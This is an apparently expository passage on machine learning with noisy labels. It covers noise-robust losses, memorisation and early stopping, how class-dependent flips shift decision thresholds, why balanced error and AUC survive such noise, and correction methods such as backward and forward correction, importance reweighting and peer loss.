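With a smooth convex loss, strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large weights) has nearly the same effect as using the unhinged loss. It keeps all scores near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line, and van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the direction of the solution approaches the unhinged one as the penalty grows. Heavily regularising a logistic regression therefore makes it more resistant to uniform noise but also gives it the weakness in Long and Servedio's example.

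The constant sum is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Manwani and Sastry (2011) prove in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* that the squared loss with a linear model also tolerates uniform noise. As in the linear regression described earlier, flips shrink all the weights by the same factor, which does not change the predicted classes. The squared loss is not a convex potential because it rises again once the margin exceeds 1. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, the constant sum also guarantees that noise preserves the order of every pair of models, including the poor ones.

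### Mean absolute error and slow learning

A loss needs a constant sum over all the possible labels, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that mean absolute error meets this condition. If the network gives probability u to the recorded class, the absolute differences between its output and a perfect prediction of that class add up to 2(1 − u). Summed over all c classes, this loss is 2(c − 1), whatever the network outputs.

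Long and Servedio's construction gives little reason to use mean absolute error in a network, because a network is not restricted to straight-line boundaries. Mean absolute error helps by changing how strongly a wrong label affects training. The gradient on the recorded class's raw output, before the network turns its outputs into probabilities, has size 1 − u under cross-entropy and 2u(1 − u) under mean absolute error, where u is the probability the network gives that class. The table uses half the absolute error, which changes only the scale. It also includes generalised cross-entropy, a compromise that Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed in 2018. This loss is (1 − u^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals 1 − u at q = 1.

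| Probability u given to the recorded class | Push under cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Half the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

Suppose a trained network assigns nearly all its probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat, but the recorded label is "truck". Cross-entropy pushes the network towards "truck" almost as hard as it can, while absolute error hardly pushes at all. But an untrained network with a thousand classes gives each class a probability of about 0.001, so absolute error also gives almost no push towards correct labels at the start. Training is therefore slow and can stall. Later in training, the same problem affects difficult examples with correct labels.

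The generalised loss gives up some protection against noise to learn faster, and the user controls how much through q. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose a different compromise for two classes, the barrier hinge loss. It is convex and non-negative, and the losses for a score under the two labels add up to a constant only when the score is in a range around zero. Outside this range the loss rises steeply, which helps keep the model's scores inside it.

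### Memorising the wrong labels

The results so far concern expected losses, but a network trains on one fixed sample. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. Standard networks still learned to reproduce every label, although nothing they could learn from those labels would help with new images. A network with this capacity can also fit all the wrong labels in a partly mislabelled dataset.

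Such memorisation causes errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the recorded label of the closest training example and so reproduces its own training labels perfectly. With two well-separated classes and 40% of labels flipped, it is wrong on 40% of new examples. More data does not help, because each prediction still depends on one label. Averaging over more labels reduces the error to 32% with a majority vote among the nearest 5 examples, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. The accuracy-optimal classifier makes no errors in this setting.

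Networks trained on noisy labels often predict more accurately than a nearest-neighbour classifier. Zhu and colleagues' digit network still classified 91.3% of test images correctly when 80% of its training labels were wrong, while copying the recorded label of the nearest training image would have been right on about 20%. Studies from 2017 onwards found that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual exceptions.

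When a linear model starts with all weights at zero, every score is zero, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. The first step of gradient descent therefore follows the average of y·x over the recorded labels. Uniform noise leaves the direction of this average unchanged, apart from sampling error, which is why the early steps are safe. Once the model fits the correctly labelled examples, their weight in the gradient shrinks. Under cross-entropy, a mislabelled example keeps nearly the maximum weight if the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. The last phase of training therefore consists largely of fitting the wrong labels.

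### Early stopping and small-loss selection

Early stopping ends training before this last phase. The developer sets some examples aside, measures the model's accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the version that scores highest. Under uniform noise, the labels on these examples can be noisy too, as long as there are enough of them.

Small-loss selection uses the same order of learning to pick out individual errors. Suppose a network partway through training on ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly. A correct label then has a cross-entropy loss of 0.11 and a wrong one a loss of 4.5. If the developer believes 40% of labels are wrong, they can train at each step on only the 60% of examples with the smallest losses.

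Small-loss selection needs an estimate of the noise rate, and it discards correctly labelled examples that are rare or difficult, since these also have high losses early in training. A network that picks its own training examples can also reinforce its early mistakes. To address this, Bo Han and colleagues introduced co-teaching in 2018, in which two networks train side by side and each selects the small-loss examples for the other. Early stopping and small-loss selection suit uniform noise because its errors have no pattern. If annotators regularly label one kind of dog as a wolf, a network learns this error as early as any other consistent pattern.

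### When fitting the noise is harmless

A model can memorise noise and still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, study when overfitting stops being benign, using a simplified model of images. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other contains random noise unrelated to the class. The labels are all correct, so the noise a network can memorise is in the inputs.

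During training, the weights of their two-layer network become a sum of a part aligned with the signal and one part for each training example, aligned with that example's random patch. The network can use either kind of part to fit an example. In high dimensions, the random patch of a new example is nearly at right angles to every patch in the training data, so each memorised part adds only a small random amount to the new example's score. If the signal is strong relative to the noise, the signal part outweighs these additions and the network predicts well despite memorising. If the signal is weak, training fits the random patches before the network has learned much of the signal. In this case, Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss arbitrarily small while the test error stays at least 0.24.

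By the same reasoning, a memorised wrong label should be harmless when the network fits it through details unique to that example, and harmful when fitting it changes how the network handles features that other examples share. The nearest-neighbour classifier is an extreme case of this harm, since each wrong label decides the prediction for the points nearest to it. Even when its decisions are unharmed, a network that has fitted every recorded label is nearly certain about all of its training examples, so its predicted probabilities there match neither those of the clean labels nor those of the recorded ones.

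Huang and colleagues then add label noise on purpose, flipping a new random selection of a small share of the labels at every training step. In the weak-signal case, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error becomes vanishingly small when the number of input dimensions is large compared with the square of the number of examples. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, a standard 16-layer network also did better with the flips than without, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise in the images.

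These flips are redrawn on every pass, unlike the errors in a real dataset, which the network can memorise because they stay the same. Since the network cannot predict a fresh flip, the flips on average add only Lee and Barber's penalty on confident scores, which makes it harder for the network to fit the random patches.

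## Class-dependent noise: how the decision threshold shifts

With two classes, uniform noise pulls every probability towards one half, which leaves the cut-off of 1/2 in the right place. Unequal flip rates pull probabilities towards a different point, ρ−/(ρ+ + ρ−), and the cut-off moves. To find where it goes, put η = 1/2 into the two-class equation η̃ = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)η + ρ−. The result is

η̃ = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2.

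A classifier that predicts the positive class wherever η̃ exceeds this value makes the same decisions as the accuracy-optimal classifier for clean labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) and *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) both give this threshold. It depends only on the difference between the flip rates, so rates of 30% for positives and 20% for negatives give the same threshold, 0.45, as rates of 10% and zero.

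Noise-ignorant training keeps the cut-off at η̃ = 1/2. Solving the equation for η shows that the model then predicts positive only where

η > (1/2 − ρ−)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

| Flip rates | Correct cut-off on η̃ | True probability above which a noise-ignorant model predicts positive |
|---|---|---|
| ρ+ = 0.20, ρ− = 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ρ+ = 0.143, ρ− = 0.023 (diabetes records) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| ρ+ = 0.40, ρ− = 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
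| ρ+ = 0, ρ− = 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| ρ+ = 0.60, ρ− = 0 | 0.20 | never |

### Which cases the model misses

Suppose a clinic fails to record 40% of true cases and never records a false one. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 70%, only 42 files show the condition. A model trained on these files predicts that all 100 patients are healthy and is wrong about 70 of them, whereas predicting the condition would be wrong about only 30. The missing records change the prediction in the same way for every patient whose true risk lies between 50% and 83%, and don't affect predictions for other patients.

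How much the error rate rises depends on how many patients fall in that range. If true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would rise from 25% to 36%. Because the model would predict the class that the clinic under-records too rarely, it would miss 69% of true cases instead of 25%, while false alarms among healthy patients would fall from 25% to 3%.

Testing the model on held-out records from the same clinic doesn't expose the problem, because those records contain the same errors. A developer who tunes the cut-off for accuracy on them will settle on 0.5 again. Checking the model's probabilities against these records fails for the same reason. If the model correctly gives a group of patients a 70% risk but the records show the condition in only 42% of them, the model looks overconfident, and adjusting it to match the records would make it worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple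 Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this ambiguity for human annotators. An excess of positive labels may mean that the model's probabilities are too low, or that the annotator tends to say "positive".

### Why separable classes escape

If the features determine the class, η is always 0 or 1, and no patient has a risk between 50% and 83%. The recorded probability is ρ− for every negative and 1 − ρ+ for every positive. If both flip rates are below one half, these two values lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so a cut-off of 1/2 still separates the classes perfectly. With ρ+ = 0.6 and ρ− = 0, the values are 0 and 0.4, so a model with that cut-off never predicts positive. A cut-off between the two values, such as 0.2, would still separate the classes.

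Class-dependent noise also leaves the best classifier unchanged when there are more than two separable classes, provided the transition matrix is diagonally dominant in Zhu and colleagues' sense. For this case, *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier's true error is at most its shortfall from the highest possible accuracy on the recorded labels, divided by the smallest gap between a correct-label probability and a wrong-label probability in the same row of the transition matrix. For the clinic that gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a classifier 2 points below the maximum has a true error of at most 10%.

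### Ranking survives

Unequal flip rates, like uniform noise, preserve the order of patients by risk, because η̃ still increases with η whenever ρ+ + ρ− is below 1. A clinic can therefore rank its patients correctly without knowing either rate. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies class-dependent noise to gamma-ray astronomy, treats finding the threshold as the only difficulty, since a developer can learn the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels.

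This assumes that the model can represent η̃. Label flips can make that assumption false even for a model that represents η exactly. If η follows a logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, then η̃ follows the same curve rescaled to run from ρ− to 1 − ρ+, and a logistic regression cannot level off at those values. Menon and colleagues point out that a neural network with a single hidden unit can, and they used one in their experiments.

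### Two measures that do not need the flip rates

Some performance measures are safe to optimise on the recorded labels without correcting for noise. One is the balanced error, the average of the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that a classifier classifies as positive) and the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it classifies as negative). It is often used when one class is rare. In the diabetes data, a model that never predicts the condition has an error rate of 10.5% but a balanced error of 50%.

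To minimise balanced error, a classifier should predict positive wherever η exceeds the base rate π, the share of the population that is truly positive. On the recorded labels, it should predict positive wherever η̃ exceeds the recorded base rate π̃. The two rules are the same because η̃ is a straight-line function of η, and averaging over the population shows that the same function maps π to π̃, giving π̃ = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)π + ρ−. In the diabetes records, π is 10.5% and π̃ is 11.0%, and exactly the same patients are above both cut-offs.

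Menon and colleagues prove a stronger result, which covers every classifier and not just the best one. It uses the contamination rates α and β, which follow from the flip rates under class-dependent noise:

α = (1 − π)ρ−/π̃ and β = πρ+/(1 − π̃).

Measure a classifier's false negative rate on the recorded positives. A share 1 − α of them are true positives, which it misses at its true false negative rate, FNR. The other α are true negatives, which it calls negative at the rate 1 − FPR, where FPR is its true false positive rate. The recorded false negative rate is therefore (1 − α)FNR + α(1 − FPR). By the same reasoning, the recorded false positive rate is (1 − β)FPR + β(1 − FNR). Averaging the two gives

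recorded balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2.

As long as α + β is below 1, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the recorded labels also has the lowest on the clean labels. In the diabetes records, α is 0.185 and β is 0.017. If the noise is purely class-dependent, a classifier with a balanced error of 10% on the clean labels has an error of 18.1% on the recorded labels, and one with 20% has 26.1%.

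The other safe measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Draw one recorded positive and one recorded negative. If both labels are right, the positive wins with probability AUC. If both are wrong, it wins with probability 1 − AUC. If only one is wrong, the two examples belong to the same true class and each is equally likely to win. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives

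recorded AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

A model with a true AUC of 0.80 for diabetes would score 0.74 on the hospital's labels, and a perfect model would score 0.90.

Both formulas also hold when the share of positives in the dataset is unrelated to their share in the population, as when a developer collects the two classes separately. They require only that the contamination within each recorded class not depend on the features.

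Menon and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping training labels in standard datasets, repeating the corruption 100 times for each pair of noise rates. They set the cut-off at the recorded base rate and measured performance on clean test labels. The table compares results from clean training labels with results from the noisiest setting in the main text, ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.4.

| Dataset | Examples | Balanced error, clean → noisy | 1 − AUC, clean → noisy |
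|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 2,310 | 0.00% → 3.24% | 0.00% → 0.03% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 6.93% → 10.52% | 2.49% → 4.91% |
| MNIST digits 3 and 8 | 13,966 | 3.63% → 4.06% | 0.92% → 1.17% |

The largest dataset lost little. On Segment the ranking stayed almost perfect, but the balanced error rose by more than three points, probably because of where the cut-off fell. The classes in Segment barely overlap, so η̃ is close to 0.4 for negatives and 0.8 for positives. Only 14% of the examples are positive, so the recorded base rate, which is the cut-off for balanced error, is 0.46. That is close enough to 0.4 for small errors in the estimated probabilities to push some negatives over the cut-off. With the cut-off for accuracy, 0.6, the same models had a plain error of only 0.27%.

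Label noise makes models harder to compare when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and 5% of the labels in each true class are wrong. Healthy people then make up 84% of the recorded cases. If α is that share and β is the share of recorded healthy people who have the disease, 1 − α − β is 0.16. A 10-point difference in balanced error between two models shrinks to 1.6 points when measured on the noisy labels, and it takes far more data to detect.

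Developers can also use balanced error to choose between imperfect labellers. Suppose an AI judge marks other models' answers as acceptable or not, with the same error rates for every model. The share of answers it accepts is given by the linear formula for π̃, so the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which is one minus twice the judge's balanced error. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) simulated 100,000 choices among three judges for ranking five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error, selected the best-ranking judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by plain accuracy.

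### Why other measures need the flip rates

Menon and colleagues argue that balanced error, along with the AUC derived from it, is essentially the only measure immune to class-dependent noise. For many measures, the best classifier predicts positive wherever η exceeds some threshold t, which may depend on the base rate π. This threshold is 1/2 for accuracy and π for balanced error. The corresponding threshold on η̃ is (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)t + ρ−. Someone who sees only the recorded labels knows π̃ but not π, ρ+ or ρ−, so a measure can be immune only if its threshold on η̃ depends on π̃ alone.

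In a population with almost no true positives, π̃ is ρ− and does not depend on ρ+. There, t must be zero, because otherwise the recorded threshold would change with ρ+ while π̃ stayed the same. When t is zero, the recorded threshold is ρ−, which equals π̃. Since the rule may depend only on π̃, it must use π̃ as the recorded threshold in every other population too. In terms of clean probabilities, this means t = π, the threshold for balanced error.

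The argument allows any values for the two flip rates. If they are equal, as under uniform noise, more measures become immune, including accuracy. If ρ− = 0, recorded positives are all genuine, so a developer can measure recall, the share of actual positives that a classifier finds. Recall squared, divided by the fraction of examples that the classifier calls positive, is proportional to precision times recall, a common measure in search. Menon and colleagues credit Lee and Liu with showing in 2003 that this quantity is the same on clean and recorded labels.

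Balanced error's immunity to class-dependent noise doesn't help someone who wants to maximise accuracy. In the diabetes example, minimising balanced error means predicting the condition for everyone with a risk above 10.5%. This is sensible for a screening programme, but it produces many more false alarms than the 50% cut-off that maximises accuracy. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that if the flip rates are unknown, the recorded labels determine the accuracy-optimal classifier only when there are two equally common classes. In that case the balanced-error threshold π is 1/2, so the same classifier minimises balanced error and maximises accuracy.

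Suppose a population has two equally large groups of patients, the condition is recorded in 45% of the files in group A and 15% in group B, and the true base rate is known to be 30%. If the records are correct, most people in group A are healthy. But flip rates of ρ+ = 0.35 and ρ− = 0.15 would produce the same files from true risks of 60% in group A and zero in group B, and the same base rate. The most accurate prediction for group A is "healthy" in the first case and "ill" in the second, and more data of this kind would not distinguish the two cases. The classifier with the lowest balanced error is the same in both, because group A's true risk is above the base rate and group B's is below it. Methods that estimate flip rates from the recorded labels therefore need some additional assumption.

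### Pair flips

With several classes, class-dependent noise does the most damage when all of a class's errors go to one other class. In a pair flip, a fixed share ε of each class is mislabeled as the next class, and the last class flips to the first. Suppose the true probabilities at some x are (0.55, 0.45, 0) and ε is 20%. The first class keeps 80% of its 0.55, or 0.44, and gains nothing from the third. The second keeps 0.36 and gains 0.11 from the first, for a total of 0.47. The third gains 0.09 from the second. The most probable recorded label is now the second class instead of the first. Uniform noise at the same rate would have given (0.485, 0.415, 0.10), leaving the first class ahead.

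When only a class and the next one are plausible, the class remains the most common recorded label if its true probability exceeds (1 − ε)/(2 − 3ε). This threshold is 0.57 at a noise rate ε of 20% and 0.75 at 40%. At 50% it reaches 1, so even a class that the features identify with certainty no longer leads, because half of its labels are recorded as the next class. Above 50%, the wrong label is more common than the correct one for such a class.

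This 50% limit holds for any number of classes, whereas the tipping point for uniform noise with ten classes is 90%. The tipping point is higher when the errors are spread over more wrong classes. For separable classes whose errors divide evenly among s wrong classes, it is s/(s + 1), or 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five.

Oyen and colleagues derive these tipping points from a shortcut formula in which the recorded probability of a class depends only on its own true probability, the noise level and s. The formula assumes that all the remaining probability at x lies on classes whose labels flip into that class, and it is exact only when this is true. In the three-class example, it gives the correct 0.47 for the second class, because the first class holds all the remaining probability and flips into the second. But it gives 0.53 instead of 0.44 for the first class, and 0.20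 instead of 0.09 for the third. The three values add up to 1.20, and the formula misses that noise makes the second class the most probable. The tipping points still hold because they concern separable classes.

Researchers still use pair flips to test methods for noisy labels, often at a noise level close to the limit. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) moves 40% of the labels in each affected class to a partner class in the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At this level, the most probable label for a clear picture is still its true class. But a picture that is 70% likely to be one class and 30% likely to be its partner is labeled as the first class with probability 0.42 and as the partner with probability 0.46.

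### Test sets that rank models wrongly

Class-dependent noise in a test set changes how much each kind of mistake adds to the measured error. At the clinic that misses 40% of true cases, a model that wrongly calls a true case negative differs from the recorded label 60% of the time, but the correct answer would differ from it 40% of the time. The mistake therefore adds only 0.2 to the expected number of recorded errors. A false alarm adds 1, because healthy patients are always recorded correctly, so a missed case counts a fifth as much as a false alarm.

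Suppose half of the test patients have the condition, and 40% of those are wrongly recorded as healthy, while all healthy patients are recorded correctly. Model A misses 5% of true cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, so its true error is 7.5%. Model B misses 30% and raises false alarms for 2%, so its true error is 16%. On the recorded labels, A's error is 25.5% and B's is 24%, so the worse model looks better. A perfect model would still have the lowest error, 20%, but that doesn't help in choosing between imperfect models. Balanced error on the recorded labels ranks the two correctly, at 19.6% for A and 25.7% for B.

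Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that uniform noise below the tipping point is the only kind that guarantees choosing the right model from every set of models on every data distribution. To show how the choice can go wrong, they trained and validated decision trees of different depths on data with 42% pair flips. The depth with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

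Neural networks did much better in the same study. Toner and Storkey trained them on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, using noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop training. In 93% of these settings, the networks did at least as well as those stopped using clean held-out labels, within the variation between runs. Their theory does not explain this, but one possible reason is that successive versions of a single network differ less in the kinds of mistakes they make than separate models do. Stopping with noisy labels no longer matched stopping with clean ones once the noise was high enough to change the most probable class.

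Choosing between different models is the riskier use, and real test sets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the prevalence of originally mislabelled examples rises by 6%. These errors come from real annotation, so they probably depend on the images as well as the classes.

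## Correcting class-dependent noise with flip rates

A developer who knows the flip rates can undo most of the bias that class-dependent noise causes. For example, if ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, then 30% of truly positive examples and 10% of truly negative examples are mislabeled.

### Moving the cut-off

The simplest correction leaves training alone. The developer fits the recorded labels as if they were all correct, then predicts positive wherever the output exceeds (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2, the shifted threshold derived earlier, which is 0.4 at these rates. To get a risk estimate, the developer solves the same equation for η:

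η = (η̃ − ρ−)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

An output of 0.58 then means a true risk of 0.8, and any error in the output grows by two-thirds.

Menon and colleagues tested the shifted cut-off in the experiments described above, using both the true flip rates and rates estimated from the noisy data. At ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.4, the error on Spambase was 10.3% with the true rates and 10.8% with the estimated ones, against 6.5% for a model trained on clean labels. On the MNIST digits, the corresponding errors were 4.05%, 4.06% and 3.63%. Estimating the rates therefore added little error. Most of the increase over clean labels came from the noise itself, which makes η̃ harder to estimate.

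Some models, such as support vector machines, output scores instead of probabilities, so they have no η̃ to compare with a threshold. For these, Natarajan and colleagues use the threshold to set the loss for each mistake. A mistake on a recorded positive has a loss of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a mistake on a recorded negative has a loss of 0.4. They prove that the average loss on the recorded labels equals (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)/2 times the true error rate, plus a constant that is the same for every classifier.

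Because this holds for every classifier, the same costs can be used to compare classifiers on a noisy test set. In the earlier example of a clinic that misses 40% of true cases, model B looked better on the recorded labels than the more accurate model A. The correct costs are 0.7 for an error on a recorded positive and 0.3 for an error on a recorded negative. With these, A's average cost is 0.083 and B's is 0.108, so A correctly ranks ahead of B.

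### A loss that averages to the clean loss

Natarajan and colleagues' other method changes the surrogate loss itself. Write ℓ(+) for the loss of a prediction if the label is positive and ℓ(−) for its loss if the label is negative. The developer can see only the recorded label, so the aim is to find a cost a for recorded positives and a cost b for recorded negatives that average to the clean loss once the flips have happened. A true positive keeps its label 70% of the time and a true negative 90% of the time, which gives two equations:

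0.7a + 0.3b = ℓ(+)

0.1a + 0.9b = ℓ(−).

Their solution is

a = 1.5ℓ(+) − 0.5ℓ(−) and b = 1.17ℓ(−) − 0.17ℓ(+).

To check it for a true positive, multiply a by 0.7 and b by 0.3. The ℓ(+) terms add up to 1.05 − 0.05 = 1, and the ℓ(−) terms, −0.35 and +0.35, cancel. The same sum for a true negative, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, leaves exactly ℓ(−). For any pair of flip rates the costs are

a = [(1 − ρ−)ℓ(+) − ρ+ℓ(−)]/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

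b = [(1 − ρ+)ℓ(−) − ρ−ℓ(+)]/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that its expected value under the label noise equals the clean loss for every example and every model. The correction can also help restricted models, such as linear ones. In Long and Servedio's four-example problem, label flips made a linear model trained with the logistic loss misclassify half of the data. With unlimited data, the corrected logistic loss has the same average as the logistic loss on clean labels, so a linear model trained with it would classify all four examples correctly.

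van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extend the idea to any known corruption of the labels that some linear operation can reverse. Their examples include data in which some labels are missing, and data in which an annotator lists several candidate classes, one of them correct.

### Higher variance and negative losses

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average but can differ widely from it on any single example. Under the 0–1 loss, a correct prediction for a true positive has a clean loss of 0. With flip rates ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, its corrected loss is −0.5 if the recorded label is positive and 1.17 if it is negative. At ρ+ = ρ− = 0.45, these values become −4.5 and 5.5, and the learner needs a great many examples before they average out to nearly zero.

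Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, give an error bound that grows in proportion to

(1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−).

This factor measures how much steeper the corrected loss can be than the original. As with uniform noise, offsetting it requires multiplying the number of training examples by the factor's square.

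| ρ+, ρ− | Cost of a recorded positive | Factor | Data needed relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10 | 1.13ℓ(+) − 0.13ℓ(−) | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.20, 0.20 | 1.33ℓ(+) − 0.33ℓ(−) | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.30, 0.10 | 1.5ℓ(+) − 0.5ℓ(−) | 2 | 4 |
| 0.40, 0.40 | 3ℓ(+) − 2ℓ(−) | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45, 0.45 | 5.5ℓ(+) − 4.5ℓ(−) | 10 | 100 |

For the same total noise, the bound is worse when the flip rates are unequal. Scott and Zhang use the factor to combine datasets of different quality, weighting each by its size divided by the square of its factor. In their example of ten datasets with 100 examples each, nine have 1% of labels flipped and one has 49%. The best weighting practically ignores the noisiest dataset, and giving all ten equal weight makes the bound about 15 times as large.

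The minus signs also leave the corrected loss with no lower bound. The logistic losses of a score t under the two labels differ by t, so the corrected logistic loss of a recorded positive simplifies to ℓ(+) − 0.5t. This is still convex, but it falls without limit as t rises, to about −5 at t = 10 and −10 at t = 20. The loss of a recorded negative falls without limit as t decreases. A linear model trained on a large sample can't keep lowering its loss this way, because raising the score of the recorded positives also raises the score of similar examples recorded as negative. A network that can fit every example separately can drive the training loss towards minus infinity by giving each example an extreme score that matches its recorded label, and it then reproduces every wrong label.

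Natarajan and colleagues show that the logistic, squared and Huber losses stay convex after correction, but the hinge loss does not. For the hinge loss, they propose minimising the largest convex function that never exceeds the corrected loss, which they admit is difficult to compute in general.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the unbiased loss to networks with many classes, calling it *backward* correction, and compared it with an alternative. The developer computes the network's loss under each of the c possible labels and multiplies this list of losses by the inverse of the transition matrix E. The entry for the recorded label is the corrected loss. At ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, the rows of E are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9), and the rows of its inverse are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.17, 1.17),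 the same weights as before. When E is close to having no inverse, the weights become very large. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing E with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting it. This makes the correction more stable but less complete.

*Forward* correction needs no inverse. The developer treats the network's output as an estimate of the clean probabilities η and converts it to probabilities for the recorded label, using η̃ = Eᵀη, before computing the loss. If the network gives a patient an 80% chance of having the condition, the predicted chance of a positive record is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58. The cross-entropy for a recorded positive is then −ln 0.58, or 0.54. The converted predictions match the records only when the network outputs the clean probabilities, so after training the developer drops the matrix and uses the output directly.

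Forward correction also limits the loss from a single wrong label. If the network is certain that an example is negative but its recorded label is positive, ordinary cross-entropy is infinite. The forward-corrected loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, because the matrix gives negatives a 10% chance of being recorded as positive. The forward-corrected loss is also never negative.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. Backward correction gives every model, including poor ones, the same average loss it would have on clean labels. For forward correction, Patrini and colleagues prove only that the model that minimises the corrected loss is also the best model for clean labels, assuming the network can represent the clean probabilities. Forward correction still did better in most of their experiments, and they suspect that the matrix inversion in backward correction causes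 numerical problems or makes the loss harder to minimise.

A flexible network can still memorise wrong labels under forward correction. Suppose that half of the examples are truly positive and the features determine the class. A network that outputs the right class for every example has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.47, because it can't predict which labels flipped. A network that outputs the recorded label for every example has an average loss of 0.21, so training will move from the correct solution to the memorised one if it continues for long enough. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes preventing the training loss from falling below the minimum that noise makes unavoidable, which is 0.47 in this example, because any lower loss must come from memorising.

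### Reweighting the examples

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, avoid negative terms by giving each example a weight and leaving the loss as it is. The weight is the clean probability of the label divided by its recorded probability. For a recorded positive it is

η/η̃ = (η̃ − ρ−)/[(1 − ρ+ − ρ−)η̃],

and for a recorded negative it is (1 − η)/(1 − η̃). A label that is common in the records but unlikely to be true gets a small weight.

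| Clean η | Recorded η̃ | Weight of a recorded positive | Weight of a recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0 |

The weighted average of any loss over the recorded labels equals its average over the clean labels. The weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex and a loss that is bounded below stays bounded below.

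The method needs a good estimate of η̃ at each training example before the main training. Liu and Tao found that ordinary probabilistic classifiers estimated it poorly, and instead estimated how much more common each kind of example is within one recorded class than in the data as a whole. A network that has memorised its training labels would be useless for this step because it would assign a probability near 1 to every recorded label. The formula would then give every recorded positive a weight of 1.5 and every recorded negative a weight of 1.17, whether or not the label was right.

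### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) introduces a loss function for noisy labels that doesn't require the flip rates. It adapts a method from economics for paying people to report honestly when no one can verify their answers. That method pays a person for agreeing with a colleague about the same case, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, measured by comparing their answers to different cases. Similarly, peer loss takes the usual loss for each training example, then draws two other examples at random and subtracts the loss of the prediction for one against the recorded label of the other.

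The average loss on the recorded labels is the sum of two parts. The first is (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) times the average loss on the clean labels. The second is the average of ρ+ℓ(−) + ρ−ℓ(+), which depends on the model's predictions but not on the true labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the second part, so it also appears in the subtracted term and cancels. The average peer loss on recorded labels is therefore (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) times the average peer loss on clean labels. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rates, only that they sum to less than 1.

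The developer pays for this in what the loss measures. With the 0–1 loss, the clean peer loss equals

2π(1 − π)(FPR + FNR − 1),

where π is the true base rate, so minimising it means minimising the balanced error. This fits Menon and colleagues' result that balanced error is essentially the only measure immune to class-dependent noise. Peer loss gives developers a way to optimise balanced error directly in training, and it maximises accuracy only if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, Liu and Guo prove that the error rate exceeds the best achievable by at most the difference between the class shares. In the diabetes data that difference is 79 points, so the guarantee means nothing.

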